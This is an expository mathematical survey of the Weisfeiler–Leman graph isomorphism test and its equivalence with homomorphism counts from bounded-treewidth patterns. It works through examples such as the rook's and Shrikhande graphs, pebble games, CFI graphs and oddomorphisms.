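For every k ≥ 1, k-WL fails to distinguish two graphs exactly when every pattern of treewidth at most k has the same number of homomorphisms into both. For k = 1, this is the theorem about trees. Dvořák and, independently, Dell and colleagues proved it for all k. Aivasiliotis and colleagues extended it to structures whose relations may link more than two elements.

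### From colours to counts

Let k ≥ 2, and let F be a pattern of treewidth at most k. We may assume that F has at least k + 1 vertices, because we can add isolated vertices, each of which multiplies the count by the number of vertices in the host graph.

Such a pattern has a tree decomposition in which every bag has k + 1 vertices and neighbouring bags share exactly k of them. We insert the k shared vertices as a small bag between each pair of neighbouring large bags, and we choose a small bag as the root. (If there is only one large bag, any k of its vertices can form the root.)

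For a small bag with vertices x₁, …, xₖ and a k-tuple **v** = (v₁, …, vₖ) of vertices in the host graph, let N(**v**) be the number of homomorphisms from the part of the pattern in and below this bag that send each xᵢ to vᵢ. We show by induction, from the bottom of the tree up, that N(**v**) depends only on the colour of **v**.

A large bag below the small one adds a single vertex y. If y is mapped to w, we have to check the edges inside the large bag and count the ways to continue below it. The bundle for w contains the colours of the k tuples obtained by replacing one entry of **v** with w. Together with the colour of **v**, these colours determine all adjacencies among v₁, …, vₖ and w, so we can check the edges. Each small bag directly below the large one omits one of its k + 1 vertices, so its image is **v** or one of those k tuples. By induction, the colour of that image determines the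 number of ways to continue. As with trees, we multiply these numbers over the branches.

The sum over all w then depends only on the multiset of bundles, which is part of the next colour of **v**. If several large bags hang below the same small bag, we multiply their sums. At the root, we sum N(**v**) over all tuples **v**. If each colour occurs equally often in two graphs, their totals are the same.

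The four-cycle with vertices 1, 2, 3, 4 is an example for k = 2. The small bag {1, 3} lies between the large bags {1, 2, 3} and {1, 3, 4}. If 1 goes to u and 3 goes to v, then 2 and 4 can each go to any common neighbour of u and v, so the number of ways to place them is the square of the number of common neighbours. One round of 2-WL records the number of common neighbours, since it counts the bundles "adjacent, adjacent".

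The argument also works for single vertices. *Homomorphism Counts as Structural Encodings for Graph Learning* (2024), crediting Lanzinger and Barceló, states that if two vertices have the same k-WL colour, then every pattern of treewidth at most k with one marked vertex has equally many homomorphisms sending the marked vertex to each of them.

### The rook's graph and the Shrikhande graph

The six-cycle and the disjoint union of two triangles have the same number of homomorphisms from every tree, but different numbers from the triangle. For k = 2, there is a pair of 16-vertex graphs with the same number of homomorphisms from every graph of treewidth at most 2, but different numbers from some graph of larger treewidth.

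The vertices of the rook's graph are the squares of a 4 by 4 chessboard, and two squares are adjacent if they lie in the same row or column. The vertices of the Shrikhande graph are the pairs (a, b) of integers from 0 to 3. Two pairs are adjacent if their difference modulo 4 is (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) or the negative of one of these.

In both graphs every vertex has six neighbours, and any two different vertices, adjacent or not, have two common neighbours. This fixes the bundles of every pair (u, v). The table sorts the 16 vertices w by their relation to u and v.

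| Pair (u, v) | Number of ordered pairs | w is u or v | Other w adjacent to both | Other w adjacent to one | Other w adjacent to neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 16 | 1 | 6 | 0 | 9 |
| Adjacent | 96 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Different, not adjacent | 144 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 4 |

The number of vertices adjacent to u but not v equals the number adjacent to v but not u. Pairs of the same type therefore have the same bundles, so no round of 2-WL splits the three starting colours, and each colour occurs equally often in both graphs. By the theorem, the two graphs have equal homomorphism counts from every pattern of treewidth at most 2.

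| Pattern | Treewidth | Rook's graph | Shrikhande graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge | 1 | 96 | 96 |
| Triangle | 2 | 192 | 192 |
| Four-cycle | 2 | 1536 | 1536 |
| Four-cycle with one diagonal | 2 | 384 | 384 |
| Complete graph on four vertices | 3 | 192 | 0 |

The four-cycle's count is the sum of the squared numbers of common neighbours, 16 · 36 + 96 · 4 + 144 · 4.

The complete graph on four vertices separates the pair. In the rook's graph, the only sets of four mutually adjacent squares are the four rows and four columns, and each gives 24 homomorphisms. In the Shrikhande graph, the two common neighbours of two adjacent vertices are never adjacent to each other, so no four vertices are mutually adjacent. For example, (0, 0) and (1, 0) have the common neighbours (1, 1) and (0, 3), which are not adjacent because they differ by (1, 2).

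The graphs also differ around a single vertex v. In the rook's graph, the six neighbours of v form two triangles, one in its row and one in its column, whereas in the Shrikhande graph they form a six-cycle. A homomorphism that maps one vertex of the pattern to v must map the other three to a triangle among v's neighbours. The rook's graph has 12 such maps for each of its 16 vertices, or 192 homomorphisms in total, and the Shrikhande graph has none because a six-cycle contains no triangle.

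### From counts to colours

For the converse, we need to show that if some colour occurs more often in one graph than in the other, then some pattern of treewidth at most k has different homomorphism counts in the two graphs. *Going Deep and Going Wide* (Adler, Fluck and colleagues, 2025) gives an elementary proof that follows Dvořák's. The proof uses logical formulas, but the same construction works for colours.

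Let some vertices of a pattern carry labels from 1 to k + 1. If we assign a host vertex to each label, the count of the labelled pattern is the number of homomorphisms that send every labelled vertex to the host vertex assigned to its label. Gluing two patterns together at equal labels multiplies their counts. Removing a label adds up the counts over all host vertices that the label could have had. One can also form a linear combination of patterns, a finite sum with real coefficients, whose count is the same combination of the individual counts. With at most k + 1 labels in use at any time, the labelled vertices always fit into one bag, so the patterns never exceed treewidth k. (Gluing can create an edge from a vertex to itself. Such a pattern has no homomorphisms into our graphs, so we can drop it.)

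For hosts with n vertices, we now build a combination for each colour whose count is 1 at tuples of that colour and 0 at all other tuples.

1. For the starting colours, an edge between two labelled vertices tests adjacency, and a single vertex with two labels tests equality.
2. Suppose we have such combinations for every colour in round i. A bundle consists of k colours, so we glue together the k corresponding combinations, with w under an extra label. The result has the count 1 if w has this bundle and 0 otherwise.
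3. Removing the label of w gives a combination that counts the vertices w with this bundle.
4. This count is a whole number between 0 and n. For each m, some polynomial has the value 1 at m and 0 at all other whole numbers in this range. Gluing copies of a combination together gives its powers, so we can apply the polynomial to the combination.
5. Gluing the results for all bundles to the combination for the old colour gives a combination for the colour in round i + 1.

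Removing all the labels gives a combination of patterns that counts the tuples of one colour. If two graphs with n vertices have different numbers of these tuples, the combination has different values on the two graphs, so at least one of its patterns has different homomorphism counts.

In the six-cycle and the two triangles, the path on three vertices with labelled ends has count x, the number of common neighbours of the two labelled vertices, which is 0, 1 or 2. The polynomial 2x − x² is 1 at x = 1 and 0 at the other two values. Gluing two of these paths at their ends gives a four-cycle, whose count is x². Adding an edge between the labelled vertices turns the combination into twice the triangle minus the four-cycle with one diagonal. With the labels removed, this combination counts the ordered adjacent pairs with exactly one common neighbour, which gives 2 · 12 − 12 = 12 for the two triangles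 and 0 for the six-cycle. The triangle and the four-cycle with one diagonal both have treewidth 2.

The polynomials make the patterns grow quickly, and Lichter and Vinall-Smeeth prove that some pairs of graphs require patterns of exponential size. Dell and colleagues prove the converse differently, by extending their argument for trees. They replace the tree unfolding at a vertex with a graph that has a tree decomposition whose bags follow the tuples reached by exchanging one vertex at a time. The counts from patterns of treewidth at most k are a linear transformation of the colour counts, and factorising this transformation into triangular matrices shows that it is invertible.

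It follows that k-WL decides isomorphism between graphs of treewidth at most k, a result that appears in *On the Expressive Power of Homomorphism Counts* (2021). The argument uses Lovász's equation hom(F, G) = Σ surj(F, F′) · sub(F′, G). If G has treewidth at most k, so do all its subgraphs, and the terms for every F′ of larger treewidth are zero. We can therefore solve the equations using only patterns of treewidth at most k, and the proof of Lovász's theorem still works. For k = 1, this means that colour refinement decides whether two forests are isomorphic.

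### Counting logic

Three further tests are equivalent to k-WL. One uses counting logic, whose formulas are built from x = y and Exy (x and y are adjacent), the connectives "and", "or" and "not", and quantifiers such as ∃≥ᵗx, "there are at least t vertices x such that". Two graphs are k-WL-equivalent exactly when they satisfy the same sentences with at most k + 1 variables.

A sentence may use the same variable several times. For example,

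∃x ( ∃⁼¹y Exy ∧ ∃y ( Exy ∧ ∃⁼³x Eyx ) )

means that some vertex of degree 1 has a neighbour of degree 3. It has two variables, and x has a new meaning in the innermost part. The sentence is true in the four-cycle with a tail and false in the triangle with a tail, which colour refinement also distinguishes.

The logical version makes it easy to show that k-WL detects a property, since it is enough to express the property with k + 1 variables. It also gives negative results. "There are four mutually adjacent vertices" can be expressed with four variables but not with three, because the rook's graph and the Shrikhande graph satisfy the same three-variable sentences and only the rook's graph has four such vertices.

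For every pattern F of treewidth at most k and every number m, Adler and colleagues construct a sentence of this logic with k + 1 variables that is true in G exactly when hom(F, G) = m. Conversely, as in the proof above, they turn each sentence into a linear combination of patterns whose count is 1 in n-vertex graphs where the sentence is true and 0 in those where it is false.

The nesting depth of the quantifiers corresponds to the number of rounds. Lichter and Vinall-Smeeth note that the least depth and the least number of rounds needed to separate two graphs differ by at most k. Adler and colleagues study sentences with at most k + 1 variables and at most q nested quantifiers. The patterns that match these sentences have a tree decomposition of width at most k in which the bags on any path down from the root together contain at most q different vertices.

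A single decomposition has to meet both the width bound and the depth bound. Every width-1 decomposition of the path on seven vertices has a branch with at least four vertices. With width 2, three are enough, since we can start with the middle vertex of the path and then take the middle vertex of each half. When q is sufficiently larger than k, some patterns have one decomposition that is narrow enough and another that is shallow enough, but none that is both. Adler and colleagues prove that adding these patterns gives a strictly finer test.

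### The pebble game

The bijective pebble game has two players, Spoiler and Duplicator, and k + 1 pairs of pebbles. Spoiler tries to show that two graphs G and H differ, and Duplicator tries to prevent this. If the graphs have different numbers of vertices, Spoiler wins immediately. Otherwise, each round has the following steps.

1. If all the pebbles are on the graphs, Spoiler removes one pair.
2. Duplicator chooses a one-to-one matching between all the vertices of G and all the vertices of H.
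3. Spoiler picks a vertex of G and places one pebble of a free pair on it and the other on its match in H.
4. Spoiler wins if the pebbled vertices of the two graphs do not correspond, that is, if two pebbles are on equal or adjacent vertices in one graph while their partners are not in the other.

Duplicator wins by avoiding defeat forever. Spoiler can force a win exactly when k-WL distinguishes the graphs.

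Let G be two triangles, one of which has vertices a, b and c, and let H be the six-cycle with vertices 1 to 6 in order. With three pairs of pebbles (k = 2), Spoiler wins in three rounds. In round 1, Spoiler picks a, and we may suppose its match is 1. In round 2, Duplicator must match b with 2 or 6, since otherwise Spoiler picks b and wins at once. Suppose the match is 2 and Spoiler picks b. In round 3, Spoiler picks c and wins whatever its match is, because c is adjacent to both a and b, but no vertex of the six-cycle is adjacent to both 1 and 2.

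Duplicator survives with two pebble pairs. At the start of each round after the first, at most one pair is left on the graphs. Duplicator matches the pebbled vertex of G with the pebbled vertex of H, the two neighbours of one with the two neighbours of the other, and the remaining three vertices of G with the remaining three of H, so Spoiler's next pebble cannot reveal a difference.

Spoiler needs four pairs of pebbles on the rook's graph and the Shrikhande graph. The first pair marks a vertex in each graph. Duplicator then has to match neighbours of one marked vertex with neighbours of the other, so Spoiler can use the other three pairs to play the game above on these neighbourhoods, which are two triangles and a six-cycle. With only three pairs, Duplicator can use the table of bundles. Whenever two pairs remain, the pebbled vertices are of the same type in both graphs, so each kind of bundle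 occurs equally often in both, and Duplicator can match vertices that have the same bundle.

The game is useful for proving that k-WL does not distinguish two graphs, because one only needs to describe a strategy for Duplicator, without computing any colours.

### Linear equations for partial matchings

Fractional isomorphism also has a higher-dimensional version. Dell and colleagues write it as a system of equations with an unknown X_π for every set π of at most k + 1 pairs (v, w), where v is a vertex of G and w is a vertex of H. The equations are

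- X_∅ = 1
- X_π = 0 if π matches equal vertices with different ones, or adjacent vertices with non-adjacent ones
- Σᵥ X_{π ∪ {(v, w)}} = X_π for every w and every π with at most k pairs, and likewise for sums over w with v fixed

One can think of X_π as the probability that a randomly chosen isomorphism from G to H contains all the pairs in π. If G and H are isomorphic, these probabilities satisfy the equations. The system has a nonnegative solution exactly when k-WL does not distinguish the graphs, so a solution can exist even if they are not isomorphic.

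For the six-cycle and the two triangles, k = 1 allows sets of up to two pairs. Each single pair gets the value 1/6. A set of two pairs gets 1/12 if it matches adjacent vertices with adjacent ones, and 1/18 if it matches distinct non-adjacent vertices with distinct non-adjacent ones. All the sums are then correct, since 2 · 1/12 = 3 · 1/18 = 1/6.

For k = 2, the system has no solution. The variable for any three pairs that match a, b and c with vertices of the six-cycle is 0, because the six-cycle contains no triangle. Summing over the possible partners of c shows that the variable for any two pairs that match a and b is also 0. Summing over the partners of b and then of a gives X_∅ = 0, which contradicts the first equation.

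This version connects k-WL to optimisation. The Sherali–Adams method strengthens a linear program in levels by adding unknowns for larger and larger sets of the original unknowns. Dell and colleagues note that the system for sets of at most k pairs lies between levels k − 1 and k of this method when it is applied to fractional isomorphism. For fixed k, the system has polynomially many unknowns in n, so a linear programming algorithm can solve it in polynomial time.

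### Products, unions and complements

The theorem makes it easy to show that some operations on graphs preserve WL-equivalence. The categorical product G × H has a vertex (g, h) for each vertex g of G and each vertex h of H, and (g, h) is adjacent to (g′, h′) if g is adjacent to g′ and h is adjacent to h′. A map into the product is a pair of maps, one into each factor, and it is a homomorphism exactly when both of them are. Hence

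hom(F, G × H) = hom(F, G) · hom(F, H).

If G and G′ are k-WL-equivalent, then so are G × K and G′ × K for every graph K. The same proof works for equivalence defined by homomorphism counts from any class of patterns. *Topological and Geometric Perspectives on Homomorphism Indistinguishability* (van Dobben de Bruyn, Marquès and colleagues, 2026) includes preservation under products among the axioms that characterise the relations arising from homomorphism counts.

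A product can also remove a difference between graphs. If K is a single edge, its product with the six-cycle and its product with the two triangles both consist of two disjoint six-cycles. The number of homomorphisms from the triangle distinguishes the original graphs, but it is 0 for both products because the triangle has no homomorphism into an edge.

A connected pattern maps entirely into one of the two parts of a disjoint union, so its count is the sum of its counts into the parts. In the complement of G, adjacent vertices become non-adjacent and vice versa, so a homomorphism from F to the complement must send each edge of F to two vertices that are neither equal nor adjacent in G. For each edge, we can write this condition as 1 − [equal] − [adjacent], where a bracket is 1 if its condition holds and 0 if not. Multiplying out over all the edges of F gives a signed sum of counts into G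 from patterns in which each edge of F has been deleted, contracted to a point or kept. For a single edge, the sum is n² − n − 2m, where n and m are the numbers of vertices and edges of G. Deleting and contracting edges never increases the treewidth, so k-WL-equivalent graphs have k-WL-equivalent complements.

Seppelt (2023), in *Logical Equivalences, Homomorphism Indistinguishability, and Forbidden Minors*, proves a converse. Suppose that adding any new pattern to a class makes the test finer. If the test's equivalence relation is preserved under complements, then the class is closed under deleting vertices and edges and contracting edges.

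### How much equivalence survives an operation?

Other operations guarantee only a weaker equivalence. Kunisky and Sawczuk define the transfer parameter of a graph operation at k as the least t such that applying the operation to any two t-WL-equivalent graphs gives k-WL-equivalent graphs. Their main example is the line graph L(H), which has a vertex for each edge of H, with two vertices adjacent if the edges share an endpoint. The transfer parameter of the line graph operation is 1 for k = 1 and 2k + 1 for every k ≥ 2.

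The proof expands a count into L(H) as a linear combination of counts into H. If the pattern is a single edge, the count into L(H) is the number of ordered pairs of different edges of H that share an endpoint. This number is hom(P, H) − hom(E, H), where P is the path on three vertices and E is the edge. For the triangle with a tail, it is 22 − 10 = 12, so the line graph has six edges.

In general, each vertex of the pattern becomes an edge of H, which has two endpoints. A bag with k + 1 vertices therefore becomes a bag with at most 2k + 2 vertices, so the new patterns have treewidth at most 2k + 1. The case k = 1 is an exception because if the pattern is a tree, the new patterns are trees too. Joining edges one at a time at shared endpoints never closes a cycle.

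The upper bound 2k + 1 already followed from counting logic, by replacing each variable for a vertex of L(H) with two variables for the endpoints of an edge. The matching lower bound is new. Kunisky and Sawczuk construct a pattern of treewidth k whose expansion contains, with a positive coefficient, the complete graph on 2k + 2 vertices, which has treewidth 2k + 1. They then apply Neuen's theorem from *Homomorphism-Distinguishing Closedness for Graphs of Bounded Tree-Width* (2023) that every pattern of treewidth above t has different counts in some pair of t-WL-equivalent graphs. This gives a pair of 2k-WL-equivalent graphs whose line graphs k-WL distinguishes.

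The rook's graph and the Shrikhande graph show how a line graph can help the algorithm. Both line graphs have 48 vertices of degree 10, so colour refinement does not distinguish them. 2-WL distinguishes the line graphs, although it does not distinguish the original graphs. Two edges ab and cd without a common endpoint are non-adjacent vertices of the line graph, and their common neighbours are the edges between {a, b} and {c, d}. There are four of these exactly when a, b, c and d are mutually adjacent, which happens in the rook's graph and never in the Shrikhande graph. The first round of 2-WL on the line graphs detects this difference. Some graph neural networks run on line graphs to distinguish more graphs, but the transfer parameter limits the gain, because k-WL on the line graphs never distinguishes more than (2k + 1)-WL on the original graphs.

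Kunisky and Sawczuk also study a generalisation in which the new vertices are sets of r mutually adjacent vertices, and two sets are adjacent if the number of vertices they share belongs to a fixed set S. The line graph is the case r = 2 and S = {1}. For k = 1, the transfer parameter is r − 1 for every S. For k ≥ r, it is rk + r − 1 if S contains 1 but not 0. The values for k between 2 and r − 1 are open. When the new vertices are triangles, adjacent if they share exactly one vertex (r = 3 and S = {1}), the parameter for k = 2 lies between 4 and 8.

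## Which patterns can the algorithm provably not count?

Two k-WL-equivalent graphs have equal homomorphism counts from every pattern of treewidth at most k. For every pattern F of treewidth above k, however, there are two k-WL-equivalent graphs with different numbers of homomorphisms from F. Roberson (2022) proved this for k = 1 and k = 2 in *Oddomorphisms and homomorphism indistinguishability over graphs of bounded degree*, and Neuen proved it for every k in *Homomorphism-Distinguishing Closedness for Graphs of Bounded Tree-Width*.

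Roberson calls a class of patterns homomorphism-distinguishing closed if, for every pattern F outside the class, some two graphs have equal counts from all patterns in the class but different counts from F. Adding any new pattern to such a class therefore lets the test distinguish more pairs of graphs. In these terms, Neuen's theorem is that the graphs of treewidth at most k form such a class. Roberson conjectured the same for every class closed under disjoint unions, vertex and edge deletions, and edge contractions, but *Minimum orders of clique oddomorphism counterexamples* (2026) cites counterexamples to this conjecture.

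### Counts that fix other counts

Many classes are not closed in this sense. Trees are a simple example, because tree counts determine the counts from all forests. Another example is the class of 2-degenerate graphs, those in which every subgraph has a vertex with at most two neighbours. Dvořák proved that two graphs with equal counts from all 2-degenerate patterns are isomorphic. These counts therefore also determine the count from the complete graph on four vertices, which is not 2-degenerate because all its vertices have three neighbours.

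This is because one can replace an edge of a pattern with a combination of longer paths. The number of walks from u to v, given in the table, is the same in the rook's graph and the Shrikhande graph.

| Pair (u, v) | Walks with 2 steps | Walks with 3 steps | Walks with 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 6 | 12 | 96 |
| Adjacent | 2 | 16 | 80 |
| Different, not adjacent | 2 | 12 | 80 |

If we divide the first number by 6, the second by 4 and the third by −24 and add the results, we get 1 for adjacent pairs and 0 for all others. We can therefore replace each of the six edges of the complete graph on four vertices with this combination of paths. The count then becomes a weighted sum of 3⁶ = 729 counts, one for each way of replacing every edge with a path of two, three or four edges. The resulting patterns are 2-degenerate, because each new vertex has only two neighbours and a subgraph without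 new vertices has no edges. The complete graph on four vertices has different counts in the rook's graph and the Shrikhande graph, so at least one of these 2-degenerate patterns must have different counts too.

A similar combination exists for any two graphs. Some polynomial p with no constant or linear term satisfies p(λ) = λ for every eigenvalue λ of either adjacency matrix. Then p(A) = A for both matrices A, so an edge can be written as a linear combination of paths with two or more edges. Homomorphism counts from 2-degenerate patterns therefore determine those from all patterns and, by Lovász's theorem, the graph.

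Replacing edges with paths never lowers the treewidth of a pattern, so this method does not let 2-WL count homomorphisms from the complete graph on four vertices. To rule out every other method, we need, for each pattern of treewidth above k, a pair of k-WL-equivalent graphs with different numbers of homomorphisms from that pattern.

### CFI graphs

Cai, Fürer and Immerman published a construction of such pairs in 1992 to show that no fixed k makes k-WL a complete isomorphism test. Their construction turns a connected base graph B into two graphs, B₀ and B₁.

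1. For every vertex v of B and every set S containing an even number of the edges at v, B₀ has a vertex (v, S).
2. Two vertices (v, S) and (w, T) are adjacent if vw is an edge of B and S and T agree on it, meaning that both contain vw or neither does.
3. B₁ follows the same rules, except that at one vertex u of B, the twisted vertex, the sets S contain an odd number of edges.

The vertices (v, S) with the same v form the fibre of v. No two of them are adjacent, and there are 2ᵈ⁻¹ of them if v has d ≥ 1 neighbours.

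It does not matter which vertex we twist. Suppose u is twisted and w is a neighbour of u. In every set in the fibre of u or w, we add the edge uw if it is missing and remove it if it is there. Two sets agree on uw after this change exactly when they agreed before, so all adjacencies stay the same. The sets at u now have even size and those at w have odd size, so the twist has moved from u to w. Since B is connected, we can move the twist along a path to any vertex.

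Let B be a triangle with vertices 1, 2 and 3. Each vertex has two edges, so the even sets at a vertex are the empty set and the set of both edges. In B₀, the three vertices with empty sets are adjacent to one another, and so are the three vertices with full sets, but no empty set agrees with a full one. B₀ consists of two triangles. If we twist vertex 1, its sets are {12} and {13}, and the vertices of B₁ form a six-cycle in the order

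(1, {12}), (2, both), (3, both), (1, {13}), (2, none), (3, none).

Similarly, a cycle of length ℓ produces two cycles of length ℓ and one cycle of length 2ℓ.

The rook's graph and the Shrikhande graph come from the complete graph on four vertices. Each vertex of this base graph has three edges, which have four even and four odd subsets, so B₀ and B₁ each have 16 vertices. A vertex (v, S) has two neighbours in each of the other three fibres, because S determines whether T must contain vw, and two sets T of the right parity then remain. Each vertex therefore has six neighbours.

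Any two vertices also have exactly two common neighbours. If the two vertices lie in different fibres, each of the two remaining fibres contains one common neighbour, because agreement with both vertices determines whether its set contains two of the three possible edges, and parity determines the third. If they lie in the same fibre, their sets agree on exactly one edge, and their common neighbours are the two vertices in the fibre at the other end of that edge whose sets agree with theirs on it. According to *All polyhedral graphs with at most 16 vertices are Schurian* (2026), Shrikhande proved that only two graphs have these numbers, the rook's graph and the Shrikhande graph.

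### Counting by parity

We can tell which graph is which by counting the sets of four mutually adjacent vertices. Such a set contains one vertex from each fibre, because vertices in the same fibre are not adjacent. The edge sets of the four vertices agree on every edge e of the base graph, so we can write xₑ = 1 if e belongs to the sets at both its ends and xₑ = 0 if it belongs to neither. The only remaining condition is that the three values xₑ at each vertex of the base graph have an even sum, or an odd sum if the vertex is twisted.

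This gives four equations modulo 2 in six unknowns. If we add them, each xₑ occurs twice, so the left-hand side is 0. In B₁ the right-hand side is 1, so the equations have no solution and B₁ has no four mutually adjacent vertices. In B₀ the right-hand side is 0, and each equation follows from the other three. Those three each halve the number of possibilities, leaving 2⁶ / 2³ = 8 solutions. B₀ is therefore the rook's graph, whose four rows and four columns correspond to these solutions, and B₁ is the Shrikhande graph.

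Lichter and Vinall-Smeeth use a more general construction, which builds a graph from a system of equations modulo 2 in which any two equations share at most one unknown. The base graph B corresponds to the system with one equation for each vertex and one unknown for each edge. They show that a system has a solution exactly when its graph is isomorphic, fibre by fibre, to the graph of the same system with every right-hand side set to 0.

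The same kind of calculation works for every pattern F. A homomorphism from F to B₀ or B₁ sends each vertex a of F to some pair (v, S). If we forget S, a homomorphism ψ from F to B remains. We can fix ψ and count the ways to choose the sets again. For each vertex a of F and each edge e of B at ψ(a), let x(a, e) be 1 if e belongs to the set chosen for a, and 0 otherwise. Modulo 2, the conditions are

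- for each vertex a of F, the sum of x(a, e) over all edges e at ψ(a) is 0, or 1 if ψ(a) is the twisted vertex of B₁
- for each edge ab of F, x(a, e) + x(b, e) = 0, where e is the edge between ψ(a) and ψ(b)

For B₀ all right-hand sides are 0, so setting every unknown to 0 gives a solution. If the system for B₁ has a solution, adding it to each solution for B₀ gives exactly the solutions for B₁, so the two systems have the same number of solutions. Summing over all ψ gives hom(F, B₀) ≥ hom(F, B₁), and the two counts differ exactly when the system for B₁ has no solution for some ψ.

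### Oddomorphisms

A system of equations modulo 2 has no solution exactly when some of its equations add up to 0 = 1. Suppose we get 0 = 1 by adding the first kind of equation for the vertices in a set O and the second kind for the edges of a subgraph F′ of F. Each unknown must then occur an even number of times. If e leads from ψ(a) to w, then x(a, e) occurs once if a is in O, and once more for each neighbour of a in F′ that ψ sends to w. So for every w adjacent to ψ(a), the number of such neighbours is odd if a is in O and even otherwise. The right-hand sides add up to 1 exactly when ψ sends an odd number of vertices in O to the twisted vertex.

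Roberson turned these conditions into a definition. With respect to a homomorphism ψ from F to B, a vertex a of F is odd if, for every neighbour w of ψ(a), ψ sends an odd number of a's neighbours to w. It is even if this number is even for every such w. A vertex can be neither. The map ψ is an oddomorphism if

- every vertex of F is odd or even
- for every vertex v of B, ψ sends an odd number of odd vertices to v

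A weak oddomorphism is a homomorphism that becomes an oddomorphism when we restrict it to some subgraph F′ of F.

The second condition applies to every vertex of B, but the equations give it only for the twisted one. For an edge vw of B, let m be the number of edges of F′ between vertices sent to v and vertices sent to w. Each odd vertex over v contributes an odd number to m and each even vertex an even number, so m has the same parity as the number of odd vertices over v and, by the same argument, over w. Since B is connected, if the number of odd vertices is odd over one vertex of B, it is odd over every vertex.

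This proves Roberson's criterion that, for a connected base graph B, hom(F, B₀) is greater than hom(F, B₁) if F has a weak oddomorphism to B, and the two counts are equal otherwise.

When B is the triangle with vertices 1, 2 and 3, the criterion should reproduce the counts for the two triangles and the six-cycle. The five-cycle, with vertices a to e in order, separates these two graphs, and this map is an oddomorphism:

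| Vertex of the five-cycle | Sent to | Its neighbours go to | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 2 and 3 | odd |
| b | 2 | 1 and 3 | odd |
| c | 3 | 2 and 1 | odd |
| d | 1 | 3 and 3 | even |
| e | 3 | 1 and 1 | even |

Exactly one odd vertex of the cycle maps to each vertex of the triangle. The last two vertices of the cycle go back and forth along the edge between 1 and 3, so both are even.

No tree has a weak oddomorphism to the triangle. Any subgraph of a tree that has an edge contains a vertex with exactly one neighbour. The image of this vertex has two neighbours in the triangle, and the vertex's single neighbour maps to only one of them, so the vertex is neither odd nor even. A subgraph without edges has only even vertices. Every tree therefore has the same homomorphism count in the two graphs, which also follows from the fact that colour refinement does not distinguish these graphs.

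The four-cycle has no weak oddomorphism to the triangle either, and neither does any other bipartite pattern. The two graphs have isomorphic categorical products with a single edge, so any pattern has equally many homomorphisms to both products. Each of these counts is the pattern's count in the original graph times its count in the edge. A bipartite pattern has at least one homomorphism to the edge, so dividing by that count shows that the counts in the original graphs are equal. More generally, Roberson shows that a cycle has a weak oddomorphism to a cycle of length ℓ exactly when its length is at least ℓ and has the same parity as ℓ.

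We can separate the four-cycle from the trees by using it as the base graph. This produces two graphs, one consisting of two disjoint four-cycles and the other of a single eight-cycle. Every vertex in both graphs has two neighbours, so colour refinement does not distinguish them, but the four-cycle has 64 homomorphisms into the first and 48 into the second.

### Neuen's argument

This choice of base graph works for every connected pattern F. The identity map from F to itself is an oddomorphism, because each vertex has exactly one neighbour over each neighbour of its image. By the criterion, F has more homomorphisms into F₀ than into F₁. It remains to show that k-WL does not distinguish F₀ and F₁ if F has treewidth above k.

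Neuen proves this by combining the bijective pebble game with the cops-and-robber game, in which cops stand on vertices of a graph and try to catch a robber whose position they know. In each round, one cop leaves their vertex and announces where they will land. Before the cop lands, the robber may run along any path that avoids the cops who stayed in place. The cops win if they land on the robber. Seymour and Thomas proved that a graph has treewidth at most k exactly when k + 1 cops can catch the robber.

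Three cops can never catch the robber on the complete graph on four vertices. The robber stands on the free vertex, and when a cop announces a move there, the robber runs to the vertex that cop has just left. Four cops win by occupying all the vertices, which agrees with the graph's treewidth of 3.

Now let B be a connected graph of treewidth above k, and let Spoiler and Duplicator play the pebble game on B₀ and B₁ with k + 1 pairs of pebbles. Duplicator imagines a cop on a vertex v of B for each pair of pebbles in the fibre of v, and a robber who escapes these cops forever. Duplicator keeps the twist where the robber is.

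Suppose the robber stands on u. We can slide the twist of B₁ to any vertex, so we may assume it is at u. The two graphs then have the same vertices and edges outside the fibre of u. As long as no pebble lies in that fibre, Duplicator can match every pebbled vertex with its copy in the other graph, and Spoiler has not won.

In the next round, Duplicator must choose a matching before knowing which vertex Spoiler will pick. So for each vertex v of B, Duplicator considers where the robber would run if the free cop went to v. The robber would run from u to some vertex u′ other than v, along a path that avoids the other cops. Duplicator slides the twist along this path and uses the result to match the fibre of v. These matchings together form a one-to-one matching of all vertices, because each fibre is matched with its counterpart exactly once.

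When Spoiler picks a vertex over v, Duplicator's response depends only on the path chosen for v. This path avoids the other cops, so sliding the twist along it changes none of the other pebbled vertices. The twist ends at u′, whose fibre contains no pebble, so Duplicator is in the same situation as before. Duplicator therefore never loses, and k-WL does not distinguish B₀ and B₁.

With three pairs of pebbles on the rook's graph and the Shrikhande graph, the twist always sits in a fibre without a pebble, but a fourth pair lets Spoiler pebble all four fibres. More generally, the complete graph on k + 2 vertices has treewidth k + 1, so it produces two non-isomorphic k-WL-equivalent graphs with (k + 2) · 2ᵏ vertices each.

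Disconnected patterns need one more step. If F has treewidth above k, so does one of its components, which can serve as the base graph. But if another component has no homomorphisms into either of the resulting graphs, hom(F, ·) is 0 for both. For example, if F consists of a four-cycle and a triangle, hom(F, ·) is 0 for both the eight-cycle and the graph made of two disjoint four-cycles, because neither contains a triangle.

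Roberson fixes this by adding a disjoint copy of the same complete graph to both hosts, large enough for every component of F to have a homomorphism into it. In the example, three vertices are enough. The four-cycle then has 64 + 18 = 82 homomorphisms into the first host and 48 + 18 = 66 into the second, and the triangle has 6 into each, so F has 82 · 6 = 492 and 66 · 6 = 396. Adding the same graph to both hosts preserves their k-WL equivalence.

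### Proofs without games

By Roberson's criterion, the main step of Neuen's proof is equivalent to the statement that if F has a weak oddomorphism to a connected graph B, then the treewidth of F is at least that of B. This would be easy to prove if B were always a minor of F (a graph obtained from F by deleting vertices and edges and contracting edges), since none of these operations increases the treewidth. But Neuen and Seppelt report in *Distinguishing Graphs by Counting Homomorphisms from Sparse Graphs* (2026) that Kristjánsson has found an oddomorphism for which B is not a minor of F.

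*Homomorphism counting from a proper immersion-closed class is not isomorphism* (Jiménez, Moore and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof for the case in which B is a complete graph on t vertices. A homomorphism from F to B is then a colouring of F with t colours in which adjacent vertices have different colours. Deleting the edges of a cycle that has only two colours preserves an oddomorphism of this kind, and so does merging two vertices of the same colour into one whose neighbours are the vertices adjacent to exactly one of the two.

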